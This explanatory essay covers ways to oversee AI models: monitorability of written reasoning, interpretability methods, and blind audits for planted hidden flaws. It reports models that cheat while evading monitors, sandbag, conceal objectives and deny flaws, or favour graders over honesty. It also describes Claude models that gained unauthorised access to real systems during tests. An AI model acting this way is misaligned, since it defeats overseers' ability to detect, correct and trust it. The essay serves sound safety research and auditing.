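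Penalising a model for what a monitor finds can teach it to keep cheating but stop writing about it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to pass visible coding tests while avoiding detection. A monitor then caught only 1.4% of its cheating. OpenAI says this risk is why it tries not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning text.

Anwar and colleagues also found a way to recover some of the loss. Their method samples several chains of thought for the same question and rewards each one by how much it helps to predict its own output. Leaving aside a correction for length, the reward is

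log(probability of the output after its own text ÷ average probability of the output after all the sampled texts)

Suppose the lender's model writes two texts about one file. If the probability of a refusal is 0.9 after the first text and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5, and the first text gets a reward of log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If a refusal is equally likely after both texts, the reward is zero. This training, with a limit on how far the model's behaviour could change, raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

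This reward doesn't require the text to name a cause. For example, "I am going to refuse her" perfectly predicts a refusal without mentioning the postcode. Anwar and colleagues report that faithfulness improved along with monitorability, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that.

Chen's group found that rewarding a model only for correct final answers made its reasoning somewhat more faithful, but that the gains levelled off. In two large training runs of this kind, OpenAI saw monitorability rise early and then stay about the same. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that such gains depend heavily on the training data, and that they didn't come from models relying more on their written reasoning.

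Developers can also choose a smaller model and let it reason for longer. OpenAI found that this can give nearly the same ability with more monitorable reasoning, at a higher running cost. The opposite choice is a model that does more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can do without written reasoning has doubled about once a year. On maths problems, the UK's AI Security Institute put this length at 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, a jump of about three doublings from one model to the next. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability to greater ability, while *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* suggests that recurrent depth, a design that reuses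 some layers before the model writes the next token, may also be a cause.

### Asking models about themselves

An overseer can also ask the model afterwards what influenced it. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned hints that appealed to their tendency to please the user in only 43.6% of their reasoning texts, but confirmed seeing them 89.1% of the time when asked. The higher figure is limited evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can confirm that a hint was there without knowing whether it changed the answer. OpenAI asked models whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped monitors, but mostly when they could read the new reasoning as well as the reply.

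In classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether models have access to their own states that an outside observer lacks. Training a model to predict its own behaviour gave some evidence for such access. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

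In a more direct test, researchers add a concept's pattern to a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the model to register its own state before reporting it, and accepts that some apparent self-reports are made up. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulated input, so the models may only be detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models predicted labels based on their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well.

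*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed only a model's activations, keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports about its internal states changed too. This is good evidence that an internal state can cause a report about it. It falls well short of showing that a model can correctly report why it refused a loan, and models can misdescribe even how they do a calculation.

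### What an overseer can infer from a stated reason

Suppose the postcode flag causes 20 of every 100 refusals by the lender's language model. Suppose also that the model's reasoning mentions the postcode in 14 of those 20 (70%, about the average in Young's test) and in 8 of the other 80, where the flag made no difference. An overseer who blames the flag whenever the reasoning mentions the postcode will be right in 14 of 22 cases, or 64%. When the reasoning doesn't mention it, the flag is still the cause in 6 of 78 cases, or 8%.

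At the 25% rate that Chen's group found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a mention is right in 5 of 13 cases, or 38%. In the 87 cases without a mention, one would have been right in 15, or 17%, which is hardly lower than the 20% the overseer started with.

The hint test does not cover the 8 false mentions, because it counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. It is therefore best to treat a stated reason as a suggestion about what to test. The back-office employee can test the flag by running the file several times with and without it. If the postcode never appears in the reasoning, he has no particular reason to test that too.

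Silence in a model's written reasoning is more informative when the model couldn't have done the task without writing. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to solve a hard maths problem in secret while doing a coding job. Each problem needed at least 1,000 tokens of output, and a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught Astra every time. A model can count a postcode against someone without writing that much, so its silence about the postcode is less informative.

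## Experiments that intervene inside a model

A language model can count a postcode against an applicant without mentioning it. But if the postcode changes the decision, it must also change some of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. Anyone who has the model can read and overwrite these numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computations, and they test their explanations by intervening on those computations.

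### Copying one value between two runs

The basic experiment is activation patching. Researchers run a model on one input and store its activations. They then run it on a second input, replace one activation with the stored value, let the rest of the computation continue, and measure the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

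To try this on the lender's formula, we can write it as two internal values and a result:

h1 = I − D − 1

h2 = P×D

s = h1 − h2

The refused applicant has h1 = 1 and h2 = 2, so s = −1. The first run uses her file without the flag, which gives h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and s = 1. Copying h2 = 0 from that run into her original run changes her score from −1 to 1. Copying h1 changes nothing, because it is 1 in both runs. The flag therefore caused the refusal through h2. Researchers can copy a value without knowing what it means, so the same experiment works on a network with billions of activations.

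*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the Paris run into the Rome run moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Paris answer in this context.

The result depends on which run supplies the value. Suppose we keep the applicant's flag and lower her debts to 10,000 euros instead. That run has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and ends in approval. Copying either value alone into the original run gives a score of 0, which is still a refusal. Someone who recorded only the decisions would conclude that neither value mattered, and would miss that each raised the score by one point.

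*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of output measure and the way researchers alter the input can change what patching appears to show. A checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore has auditors repeat some of the patches and vary the measures, prompts and random seeds.

Most behaviours involve many components. A set of components that produces a behaviour is called a circuit. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour breaks down when researchers switch the circuit off, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they replace the activations everywhere else. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez and colleagues, reports that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

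### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that an activation affects the output without showing what it represents. Looking at single neurons rarely helps, because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these patterns. It learns a large collection of them, called features, and has to rebuild each activation from only a few. Suppose two neurons both have the value 2, and the autoencoder has learned the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It could rebuild (2, 2) as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), or as 2 × (1, 1). Training penalises the use of many features, so the autoencoder uses only (1, 1), which might represent a flagged postcode.

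*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this training does not itself make features readable. A person or another model has to label each feature afterwards, usually by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common. Researchers usually test a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. But a label can pass this test by naming something that merely accompanies the real trigger. If every flagged postcode lies along a river, "lives near the river" would perfectly predict when the postcode feature is active.

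A label that passes this test supports only a claim about correlation. To test the causal claim that the feature affects the output in the way its label suggests, researchers suppress or strengthen the feature and watch the output. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may fail this intervention test.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To draw one, researchers build a more readable approximation of the model, which Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* calls a "replacement model". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

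The researchers gave Haiku a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step representing the state, though the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

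Attribution graphs also showed that Haiku does not add numbers the way it says it does. When it computed 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which correctly justifies the answer but does not describe what caused it.

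The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

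A person can check that 36 + 59 is 95 without knowing how the model calculated it. That knowledge matters more when they judge an answer by its working. In another example, a user asked Haiku to calculate the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked out the answer as 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. The graph showed that it divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. An overseer who followed the steps would find that 5 × 0.8 is 4, and might not suspect that the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to match.

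Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the graphs for those prompts covered only a small part of what the model computed. The graphs also treat how the model moves information between words as fixed, so they couldn't show why Haiku used the user's hint at all. Some of the tests are weaker than they look because the researchers hold certain layers at their altered values, which guarantees that effects within those layers will match the graph. A change in Haiku's answer, as with Sacramento, is much better evidence.

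### Putting activations into words

Attribution graphs take a lot of human work for each prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool that describes activations in English. It adapts two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. The score is

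1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect copy. The tools for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good score shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it describes what the activation does. For example, the text "The applicant lives near the river" might be enough to rebuild the activation that carries the postcode flag, but a reader would not learn from it that the model counts the applicant's debt twice.

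One causal test is to edit the tool's text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The tool's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit, before Opus had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the text, and added the difference to Opus's own activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common final words were then "mouse" and "house".

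In another test, the user asked for an odd number while the system's instructions said that even numbers would be rewarded. Opus almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the tool's text to say that even numbers were penalised, odd answers became more common. They concluded that the text had captured Opus's belief about the reward. The experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit could have the same effect if the activation represented the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, rather than a belief.

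The texts also contain many false claims about what the model has read. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur at several points in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the tool merely paraphrases nearby words, using twelve models that researchers had trained to conceal a secret word (moon, ship or snow). The prompts contained none of these words, yet the secret word appeared in the tool's texts at 14% to 27% of positions, so the tool must have got it from the activations.

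Finding a secret word in a model's activations is easier than telling what the model would have answered without a hint. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the autoencoder's texts reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. They established the cause by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changed. The autoencoder's performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to its design helped much. They also report an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, who tested how well several tools that read activations, including this one, predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The tools did no better than reading the transcript. A causal explanation of an output has to support such predictions, but an overseer who can rerun the model can change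 the prompt and see what happens.

### A measure of fit between an algorithm and a network

Researchers can also propose an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Geiger, Harding and Icard used this approach, called causal abstraction, when they matched their network to a circuit of gates. Researchers decide which activations stand for each of the algorithm's variables, then copy a variable's value from one run to another, once in the algorithm and once in the network. The measure of fit, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the algorithm and the network then give the same output.

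Suppose an examiner suspects that the lender subtracts a flat two points for a flagged postcode. She starts from the applicant's file without the flag, where h1 = 1, and copies in the penalty from four other files.

| File that supplies the penalty | Lender's formula | Flat penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, debts of 20,000 euros | 1 − 2 = −1, refuse | 1 − 2 = −1, refuse |
| Flag, debts of 10,000 euros | 1 − 1 = 0, refuse | 1 − 2 = −1, refuse |
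| Flag, no debts | 1 − 0 = 1, approve | 1 − 2 = −1, refuse |
| No flag, no debts | 1 − 0 = 1, approve | 1 − 0 = 1, approve |

The decisions match in three cases out of four, so the accuracy is 75% and the examiner should reject her hypothesis. If she had used only files with debts of 20,000 euros, the accuracy would have been 100%. A perfect score on a sample of interventions, like a clean test record, does not rule out failures in untested cases.

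### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even a perfect score on every possible intervention may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is. The network had just two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit in it.

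Researchers found 85 circuits in one network, each of which computed XOR perfectly by itself. There were on average 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. The researchers also used causal abstraction to test two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different places in the network.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes, none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These networks are tiny compared with a language model. The problem might be smaller in networks trained on more tasks, but Méloux and colleagues are right that someone would have to show this.

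How much it matters which internal values a model computes depends on what the explanation is for. The lender's formula can also be written as (I − 1) − D×(1 + P), with I − 1 and D×(1 + P) as its internal values. Both versions give every applicant the same score, so either would tell an applicant the same thing about how her postcode and debts affect her score. A developer who wants to remove the postcode penalty needs to know which values the software computes. Setting P×D to 0 removes the penalty, but setting D×(1 + P) to 0 makes the lender ignore debt as well.

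Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

A model may also handle examples of the same task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit for one variant can work poorly on examples of another. An auditor who has traced how a model refuses people with high debts should not assume that it refuses people with low incomes in the same way.

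### Backups and repairs

Switching off one component can give the wrong answer if another takes over. Suppose the lender's software computes P×D in two places, h2 and h3, and subtracts only the larger:

s = h1 − max(h2, h3)

Setting h2 to 0 leaves the applicant's score at −1, because h3 is still 2. Setting only h3 to 0 doesn't change the score either. An examiner who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither caused the refusal, although together they did. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they switched off one layer of a language model, later layers partly compensated. They called this the hydra effect, and Barez and colleagues give it as one reason why finding a mechanism may not be enough to control a behaviour.

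Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a developer should correct a fact in the part of the model that stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added random noise to the model's representation of its subject and then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. When the subject was the Space Needle, the noise cut the probability of the answer "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They identified the layers that stored the fact as those whose restoration brought the probability back up.

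The researchers then edited weights in one layer at a time to make GPT-J give a false answer, and compared the success of each edit with how strongly that layer had carried the fact. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

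This may be partly because the edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible change on average, which left little variation to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and the location never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model carries in other layers. Their experiments covered simple facts in fairly small models, so the result may not hold for a model's goals or its treatment of applicants.

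In the lender's original formula, patching locates the cause of the refusal at h2. The lender could correct the formula there, but it could also delete the flag from every file or add P×D back to the final score. Each repair would give the applicant a score of 1. By finding the cause, the lender learns what to correct, and it can check any of the repairs by running the files again.

### When mechanistic analysis is needed

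The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues asks whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Many researchers assume that it does, but the survey calls this assumption largely untested. It recommends output tests for quick, broad checks and treats mechanistic analysis as a costly addition to them. The survey considers mechanistic methods most needed for four purposes:

- Identifying intentions that a model's outputs hide, such as deception.
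- Understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour.
- Verifying that a model lacks a capability, since output tests can only confirm that it has one.
- Guaranteeing safety on inputs unlike those in the tests.

Understanding a mechanism is on the list almost by definition, but the other entries are things that checking outputs really can't settle. For example, no number of failed attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model proves that it can't produce them. For suspected deception, the survey recommends more than one kind of evidence. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, might flag possible deception, and researchers would then need to intervene on the model to find out whether it was right.

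Current methods help least with the last two purposes. If a circuit explains 70% of a behaviour, a dangerous capability could depend on the other 30%. An attribution graph describes one prompt, so it can't support a guarantee about every prompt. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and hard to extend to large models. Their list is therefore better read as questions that output tests leave open than as questions that mechanistic analysis can already answer.

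The list is mainly about certifying systems. A person who has to accept a single output can often check it directly. The loan applicant could learn that her postcode tipped the decision if someone reran her file without the flag.

The survey also criticises evaluations of these methods, which often report selected successes and leave out comparisons with simpler methods, such as testing outputs. It proposes checking whether a method's scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and whether the result holds with a new random seed or a reworded prompt. It also recommends testing whether people who see an explanation get better at predicting the model or fixing its errors. This is probably the most important test for an overseer, because an accurate explanation can still be too complicated to use.

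### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to explain. According to Barez and colleagues, Gao (2025) argues for a complete causal understanding of a model's computation, even if it takes substantial resources. Nanda and colleagues (2025) prioritise tools that help with particular safety tasks now, such as monitoring a model or steering its behaviour, whether or not anyone understands the whole model.

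Work on Hubinger's sleeper agents, models trained to insert security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, supports the case for useful tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a simple probe that predicted almost perfectly when the hidden behaviour would appear, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They didn't need to know how the model produced the flaws. But the probe didn't remove the behaviour, and success with one planted behaviour is weak evidence about others. Overseers would have to certify such a probe by its test record, with the same 3/n bound and exposure to distribution shift as any other classifier.

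The case for complete understanding is strongest when someone has to show that a model lacks a capability, because any unexplained part could contain it. Training models to be easier to explain makes complete understanding more feasible. Gao and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron receives input from far fewer others. The circuits for particular tasks became much smaller, and the researchers confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

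However, these models take much more computing power to train and perform worse than ordinary models of the same size. It is still difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-J, which is small by current standards, has 6 billion weights. An examiner certifying a large language model today will therefore have only partial explanations, and needs to know whether they reveal flaws that output tests miss.

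## Audits for hidden flaws with and without access to a model's internals

Blind audits test whether access to a model's internals reveals flaws that output tests miss. Researchers plant a flaw in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. Some auditors can only talk to the model, while others can also read or change its activations. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can count how often auditors with each kind of access find it.

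For example, researchers could train the lender's language model to count debt twice in flagged postcodes and to deny this when asked. An auditor could find the flaw by submitting the right pairs of files. With access to activations, the auditor might also notice a postcode feature that is active in many refusals. This would help the auditor choose which files to submit.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

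In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether four human teams could find a language model's hidden objective. They had given the model the objective of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training, and had trained it not to reveal this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find it.

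This result suggests that deeper access helps, but not that the teams succeeded because they could read activations. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, which included documents about what reward models supposedly like. Outside examiners rarely get a commercial model's training data. Only one team worked without the deeper access, so its failure could have been bad luck.

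In another audit with human teams, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that conversation alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's production monitor also had difficulty identifying GPT-6 Astra's deliberate errors.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 flaws in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The flaws included flattering users and favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so the study used a language model as the auditor and ran it 16 times on each flawed model with each set of tools.

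The researchers planted each flaw in two ways, using either example conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The weaker version of this training only showed a model good answers, while the stronger version also penalised confessions. With 14 flaws, this gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. After each investigation the auditor made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

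| What the auditor could use besides ordinary conversation | Audits that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the model's answer already filled in | 51.6% |
| Answers the model gives when its activations are pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

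The three best tools don't use activations, although they need more control over the text than an ordinary chat window allows. They worked because a second language model wrote many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation.

The five tools that used the model's internals helped most on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best tool without internals reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, the tools that used internals made the auditor slightly worse on average. Models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all tools. On these models, no tool beat ordinary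 conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Internal evidence sometimes helped the auditor find a flaw it would otherwise have missed. One document-trained model was unusually sceptical of AI regulation, and conversation alone exposed this in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and found the flaw in 8 runs. It found the flaw in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with each of two tools that only generate text. Another model gave only positive feedback to one company's researchers. None of the tools that use internals helped the auditor find this flaw, but making the model write the user's messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

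The auditor caused some of the failures. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a more capable model might use the same evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that pushing activations towards honesty often made models admit to flaws they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads.

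An examiner can use these rates to work out how far a clean audit should lower her estimate of the chance that a model is flawed. Suppose she thinks a model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and that the audit never reports a flaw in a sound model. If the audit detects 58% of real flaws and reports none in this model, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.042 ÷ (0.042 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. If it detects only 22%, the chance falls only to 8%. Her assumption about false alarms is also optimistic, and AuditBench can't test it because every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw.

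### Biased medical models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models that they had trained to answer medical questions differently depending on a patient's gender, age or race. For instance, some recommended lower doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor saw ten of a model's answers. It could also question the model and request readings from three tools that use the model's internals.

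All three tools helped auditors find race bias, which was also the bias they found most often. Age bias was the hardest to find, and pushing the model's activations towards honesty made the auditor less successful at finding it. So the value of internal access depended on the flaw, and it wasn't reliably greatest for the flaws that were hardest to find through conversation.

Audits that relied on conversation, without access to internals, worked better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on answers, so they had not taught them to mention or omit the bias in their reasoning. If the models had mentioned it less often, these audits would probably have found less.

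### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. Researchers usually plant them with brief, narrow training, and Minder and colleagues (2025) found that such training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. An automated agent that compared activations from before and after the training inferred what the training was about much better than agents that only prompted the model. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out, and an examiner may have no earlier, sound version of the model to compare.

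The same doubt applies to MacDiarmid and colleagues' near-perfect probe for sleeper agents. They built it from activations on simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. This approach would suit an auditor, who wouldn't know the trigger, because it doesn't require examples of it. But planting the behaviour may have made the difference between safe and unsafe behaviour unusually easy to detect in the activations.

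Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model, which makes the flaw harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models in which other researchers had planted a hidden decision rule, for instance about which cars to buy. The models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler training method, the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, became better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

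The medical models show that simply assuming audits of damaged models underrate the tools would not correct for this. Among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of the original's conversational ability revealed less about the bias through their activations, while among the models with a race bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more.

A partial remedy is to average the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

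new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

The flaw has its full strength at q = 1 and is absent at q = 0. In one model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while the model's medical accuracy and reasoning moved back towards the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak for the audit. Averaging makes the test of the tools fairer, but somebody still chose the flaw and inserted it deliberately.

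### Testing a motive by changing a belief

Auditors of a real model have no list of its flaws to check their findings against, and the flaw that worries them may be a motive that hasn't yet led to any bad output. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims for a high score behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developer intends, so auditors can't distinguish the two by running more tests of the same kind.

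Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives without reading any activations. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which graders prefer one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned from documents with the preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

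(rate of a style when graders prefer it and users don't) − (rate of that style when users prefer it and graders don't)

A large positive result means the model follows the grader. The styles differed only in trivial ways, such as using single or double quotation marks, so neither was better for the task.

The documents have to give two parties opposing preferences because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law preferred a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. A test that changed only the model's belief about EU law would have identified the wrong motive.

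Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. With the model trained to please graders, swapping the preferences of graders and users changed the use of one style by 81 percentage points. The method was less successful with the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured graders on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's training rather than to the measurement. Their explanation is plausible, because the model already leaned towards graders before that training, but the validation remains incomplete.

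They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model increasingly sided with graders as training went on, while its preferences among the other parties changed little. In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish its task. The documents taught it either that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, or that graders reward honesty and the leadership values finishing the task.

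| Stage of training | Broke the promise when graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An auditor who saw only the 9% might have certified the late model as mostly honest. The comparison shows that its honesty depended largely on what it believed graders reward. This is causal evidence because the researchers intervened on that belief. They could explain the behaviour by a motive without finding which activations carry it.

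The intervention affects more than its intended target. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The method also requires retraining copies of the model, so an examiner who can only submit inputs can't use it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users supposedly preferred.

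### What developers find inside their own models

Developers have started to report evidence from models' internals in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In one of two Anthropic examples that Højmark and colleagues summarise, a monitor that reads activations found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Someone who read only the text would have missed these cases. But there is no independent record of when the model was really considering a grader, so it is hard to know how many of the signs were false alarms or how many cases the monitor missed.

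The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is stronger because it includes an intervention. Anthropic found that the model's activations differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was affecting its behaviour. This was an ordinary production model with no planted flaw.

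The worst flaws that Anthropic has reported came to light in another way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

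Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further incidents as serious. Checking outputs in this way found the incidents, but only after the models had broken into real systems.

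Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it has still added new pre-release tests, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. Such a test can catch a recurrence without a causal explanation, although an explanation would help Anthropic judge where else the problem might appear.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses evidence of this kind to certify its models. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. The second claim is based on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to produce bad results, a review of the current models' training, and Anthropic's alignment assessment. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

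The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

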